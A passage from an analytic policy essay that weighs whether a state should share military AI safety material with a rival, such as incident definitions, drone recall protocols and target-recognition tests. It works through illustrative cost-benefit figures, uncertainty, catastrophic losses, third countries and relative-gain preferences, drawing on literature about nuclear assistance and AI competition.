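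Sharing the full test suite for target recognition, along with the sharer's own results, would reduce accidents the most, but it would also put the sharer at by far the largest military disadvantage. The table compares this option with the other items and with two reduced versions of the suite. All the figures are invented, and every row uses the values of $q$, $p$, $e$, $L$ and $w$ from the first example.

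| Item | $r$ | $k$ | $G$ | $X$ | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared incident definition | 10% | 0% | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Drone recall protocol | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Target-recognition suite with results | 60% | 30% | 60 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| The same suite without results | 60% | 30% | 60 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Tests for mistaken attacks only | 50% | 30% | 15 | 0.02 | 0.175 | 0.095 |

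In this case, the suite is worth sharing only if the sharer withholds the results and also removes the tests that mainly help the rival hit its intended targets. Whether to share therefore depends on $G$. Real figures could differ, since better recognition of fishing boats may be hard to separate from better recognition of warships. If the reduced suite still raised $G$ to 31 or more, it would not be worth sharing either.

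### Feaver and Niou's model of nuclear assistance

Feaver and Niou modeled a similar choice in 1996, asking whether the United States should condemn, attack or assist a new nuclear state. They identified three factors that determine the best response.

American preferences are one factor. A purist objects to any new nuclear state, while a pragmatist will accept one under some conditions. In the terms used here, a purist counts any help as a large harm in itself, whatever its effect on accidents. The arming country's size, affinity with the United States and tolerance for risk also matter. A small, friendly country has a low $w$ and a low $G$, and one that avoids risk probably has a low $k$.

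The remaining factor is how close the country is to full deployment. Feaver and Niou distinguish four phases: before the country has a weapon, after it has one but before deployment, during deployment, and after full deployment. AI has similar phases, and $k$ is likely to be smallest in the last one, when the rival already uses its drones heavily.

Unlike the formula, their model also accounts for how the country's decision to arm depends on the response it expects from the United States. They treat a confrontation with a small enemy such as North Korea as a signaling game, in which each side is unsure what kind of opponent it faces and draws conclusions from what the other does. The game has several possible equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing only its own behavior. North Korea tries to bring about one in which the United States never attacks, whatever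 kind of government it has, while the United States tries to bring about one in which North Korea never deploys.

Fixed values of $k$ and $w$ don't account for this kind of maneuvering. A government that expects free testing help as soon as its drones look dangerous has less reason to pay for its own testing, and it may field the drones sooner. A sharer could reduce this incentive by publishing the protocol or offering the same one to everyone, so that access doesn't depend on being reckless.

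The alternatives to sharing are different for nuclear weapons and AI. In 1996 the United States could still hope to keep a country from getting nuclear weapons, and helping that country meant giving up that hope. Nobody expects to keep China from having military AI, and nobody proposes attacking a rival's navy because its ship-recognition network is poorly tested. The formula compares sharing only with doing nothing because that is the realistic alternative.

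### Quantities that nobody knows

No one can fill in this formula with measured values, and some are very uncertain. In the first example, sharing is worthwhile only if the chance of an accidental war, $p \times e$, is above one in 2,000 a year, and nobody can say with confidence whether it is.

A long peace does not prove that the risk of war was low. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which examines how wars between smaller countries could draw in great powers, points out that a crisis can end peacefully despite strong pressure to escalate, if efforts to calm it are strong enough. The Cold War may have been safe, or dangerous but well managed. The paper's own estimates are qualitative. It considers AI "somewhat likely" to increase escalation in the near term, through autonomous weapons in proxy wars and shorter decision times, and expects disinformation to make crises harder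 to calm. It adds that AI could also improve early warning, and that the overall increase in risk may be small.

This uncertainty makes any precise verdict less reliable, but it affects the ranking of the items less. If an accidental war were ten times less likely than in the table, the incident definition's benefit would still equal its harm, while the recall protocol and both kinds of target test would do more harm than good. If it were ten times more likely, all of them would do more good than harm, including the full suite with results. The incident definition is thus the safest choice for a government that doesn't know the odds, because it does so little harm that even a small benefit justifies it.

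$X$ and $G$ are easier to estimate than $e$. A navy could estimate $X$ by giving a protocol to some of its own officers, having them play the enemy, and measuring how much more often they evade its drones than officers who have not read the protocol. It could estimate $G$ by simulating the same battle many times with the rival's present network and with a better one. The simulations would rest on guesses about the rival's network, but they could show whether $G$ is closer to 2 or to 60. No comparable exercise exists for $e$. Accidents between major powers are rare, and each happens in its own political circumstances.

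The quantities also affect one another. If the remaining accidents look more deliberate after testing has removed the others, $e$ rises. In the first example, a rise from 5 to about 7 percent would cancel the benefit.

### When one possible loss outweighs everything

An accidental war between nuclear powers could kill far more than 100,000 people. If $L$ is 100,000 units, or ten million lives, the benefit in the first example rises from 0.14 to 14. $G$ would then have to reach about 2,800 before sharing did more harm than good, and hardly any improvement in a rival's conventional weapons is that harmful. A supporter of sharing could conclude that the rest of the calculation is pointless.

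But a larger war is also less likely. A clash between two drones is much more likely to lead to a brief exchange of fire than to a nuclear war. If $L$ is a hundred times larger and $e$ is a hundred times smaller, the benefit is the same. An official who takes $L$ from the worst imaginable war and $e$ from minor skirmishes wrongly combines the loss from one kind of conflict with the likelihood of another.

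A larger possible loss $L$ also makes it more important to judge correctly whether the rival will take more risks. If patrols grow by 70 percent instead of 20, accidents rise by 2 percent, and with $L$ at 100,000 that rise adds a loss of 1 unit a year, or 100 lives.

The formula assumes that the rival's better systems make a deliberate war worse but no more likely. However, a stronger rival might be more willing to start one, and deliberate wars can become nuclear too. If deliberate and accidental wars would be equally terrible, the outcome for the sharer depends mostly on whether the chance of an accidental war falls by more than the chance of a deliberate one rises. In the example, a protocol that the rival adopts cuts the yearly chance of an accidental war by 0.028 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of a deliberate war from 1 percent to 1.03 percent, the sharer would be worse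 off.

Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models states that decide how much to arm when any conventional war might escalate to a nuclear exchange. More conventional strength changes the balance of power, but it also changes how long a war lasts and therefore the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange. Schram finds that a state may need larger conventional forces for deterrence once it takes this risk into account. Giving a rival better weapons could therefore affect $p \times e$ as well as $G$, and might lead the sharer to spend more on its own forces. The direction of the effect is not always obvious, because stronger forces could either shorten a war or prolong it.

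A large possible loss therefore strengthens the case for measures that cannot make a deliberate war more likely, such as a shared definition of an incident. The size of the loss does not settle whether to share target-recognition tests, since those can affect both accidental and deliberate war.

### Countries outside the rivalry

So far the benefit includes only the losses the sharer itself would avoid. An accidental war between the United States and China would also kill people in Japan, Taiwan or the Philippines, and probably disrupt trade everywhere. If these countries would together lose another 500 units, including their losses raises the benefit in the first example from 0.14 to 0.21.

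When one party creates a danger that others bear, economists call it an externality. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models competition between AI developers and separates the hazard externality from the effect of the contest. The distinction matters because fixing an externality and winning a contest call for different policies. A government that ignores its neighbors' losses will share too little even if it doesn't want to beat its rival.

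Sharing can also hurt neighbors, because the rival might use its better weapons against a small country that the sharer has not promised to defend. If there is a 3 percent chance of such a war each year and the better weapons would do the small country 5 more units of harm, the expected yearly harm from sharing rises from 0.07 to 0.145. Sharing is still worthwhile unless the better weapons would do more than about 9 extra units of harm. A country near China with a smaller navy could reasonably object to an exchange that American and Chinese officials both consider beneficial.

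The recipient might also pass the material on. *The Nuclear Revolution, Relative Gains, and International Nuclear Assistance* concludes that states have given others sensitive nuclear help in order to constrain states more powerful than themselves. If the same motive applies to AI, a rival could give an American target-recognition test to a country that causes trouble for the United States. $G$ would then have to include wars with that country. This is another reason to treat a test suite differently from an incident definition, since wider use of a definition can only help.

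Including third parties therefore changes both the harm from a stronger rival and the benefit of fewer accidents. For the incident definition, the change almost entirely favors sharing. For weapons tests, the result depends on whether the rival is more likely to enter a war with the sharer by accident or to start one with another country.

### Absolute and relative loss

The formula measures a state's losses in absolute terms, but many of the officials who oppose sharing seem to be thinking in relative terms, about how much their state will lose compared with its rival.

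To include relative loss, let $v$ be the value the sharer places on a unit of harm to its rival, compared with a unit of harm avoided at home. At $v = 0$ the sharer ignores the rival's losses. At $v = 1$ it cares only about the difference between the two. Suppose that an accidental war would cost the rival the same 1,000 units, and that in a deliberate war the better systems would spare the rival 10 units of its own losses. The benefit in the first example becomes

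$$0.14 \times (1-v)$$

and the cost becomes

$$0.05 \times (1+v) + 0.02$$

Sharing stops being worthwhile when $v$ exceeds about 0.37. At $v = 1$ the benefit disappears, because an accident that hurts both sides equally leaves neither ahead, while the loss from strengthening the rival rises to 0.12. Caring about relative position therefore weakens the case for sharing by shrinking the gain from preventing a common disaster and by adding the rival's gains to the sharer's losses.

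The result also depends on which side an accident would hurt more. If the rival would lose only 400 units in an accidental war, sharing is worthwhile until $v$ reaches about 0.66. This could apply to a sharer whose ships operate far from home, within range of the rival's coast. A government that counts the rival's dead as a loss has a negative $v$. At $v = -0.5$, the sharer gains 0.21 and loses 0.045, so sharing is clearly worthwhile.

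Caring only about being ahead of a rival leads to strange conclusions when the danger is great enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop a technology, and a single disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Because each firm cares about its own profits, the leader can have a reason to stop at a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe and wait until safety research or its competitor catches up. A firm that cared only about the gap between the two would mind the disaster only if it was ahead, because it would lose its lead, and few governments would accept that reasoning about a nuclear war.

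For smaller dangers, relative goals are more sensible. Military strength matters mainly relative to an opponent's, so a government that worries about its rival's ability to win a war is also protecting its own people. $w$ and $G$ already include much of that worry. An official who adds a separate penalty for the rival's progress should check that it does not count the same military loss twice.

American policy in the autumn of 2026 does not reveal a consistent value of $v$. On October 2, about a week after the Washington summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had instead announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six large American technology companies. Concern about helping a rival might explain this, but so might other reasons. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, raised a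 different concern after the summit: he supported dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". An official who holds that view could accept a two-country incident definition but reject a testing standard run by an international body, even if neither improved China's weapons.
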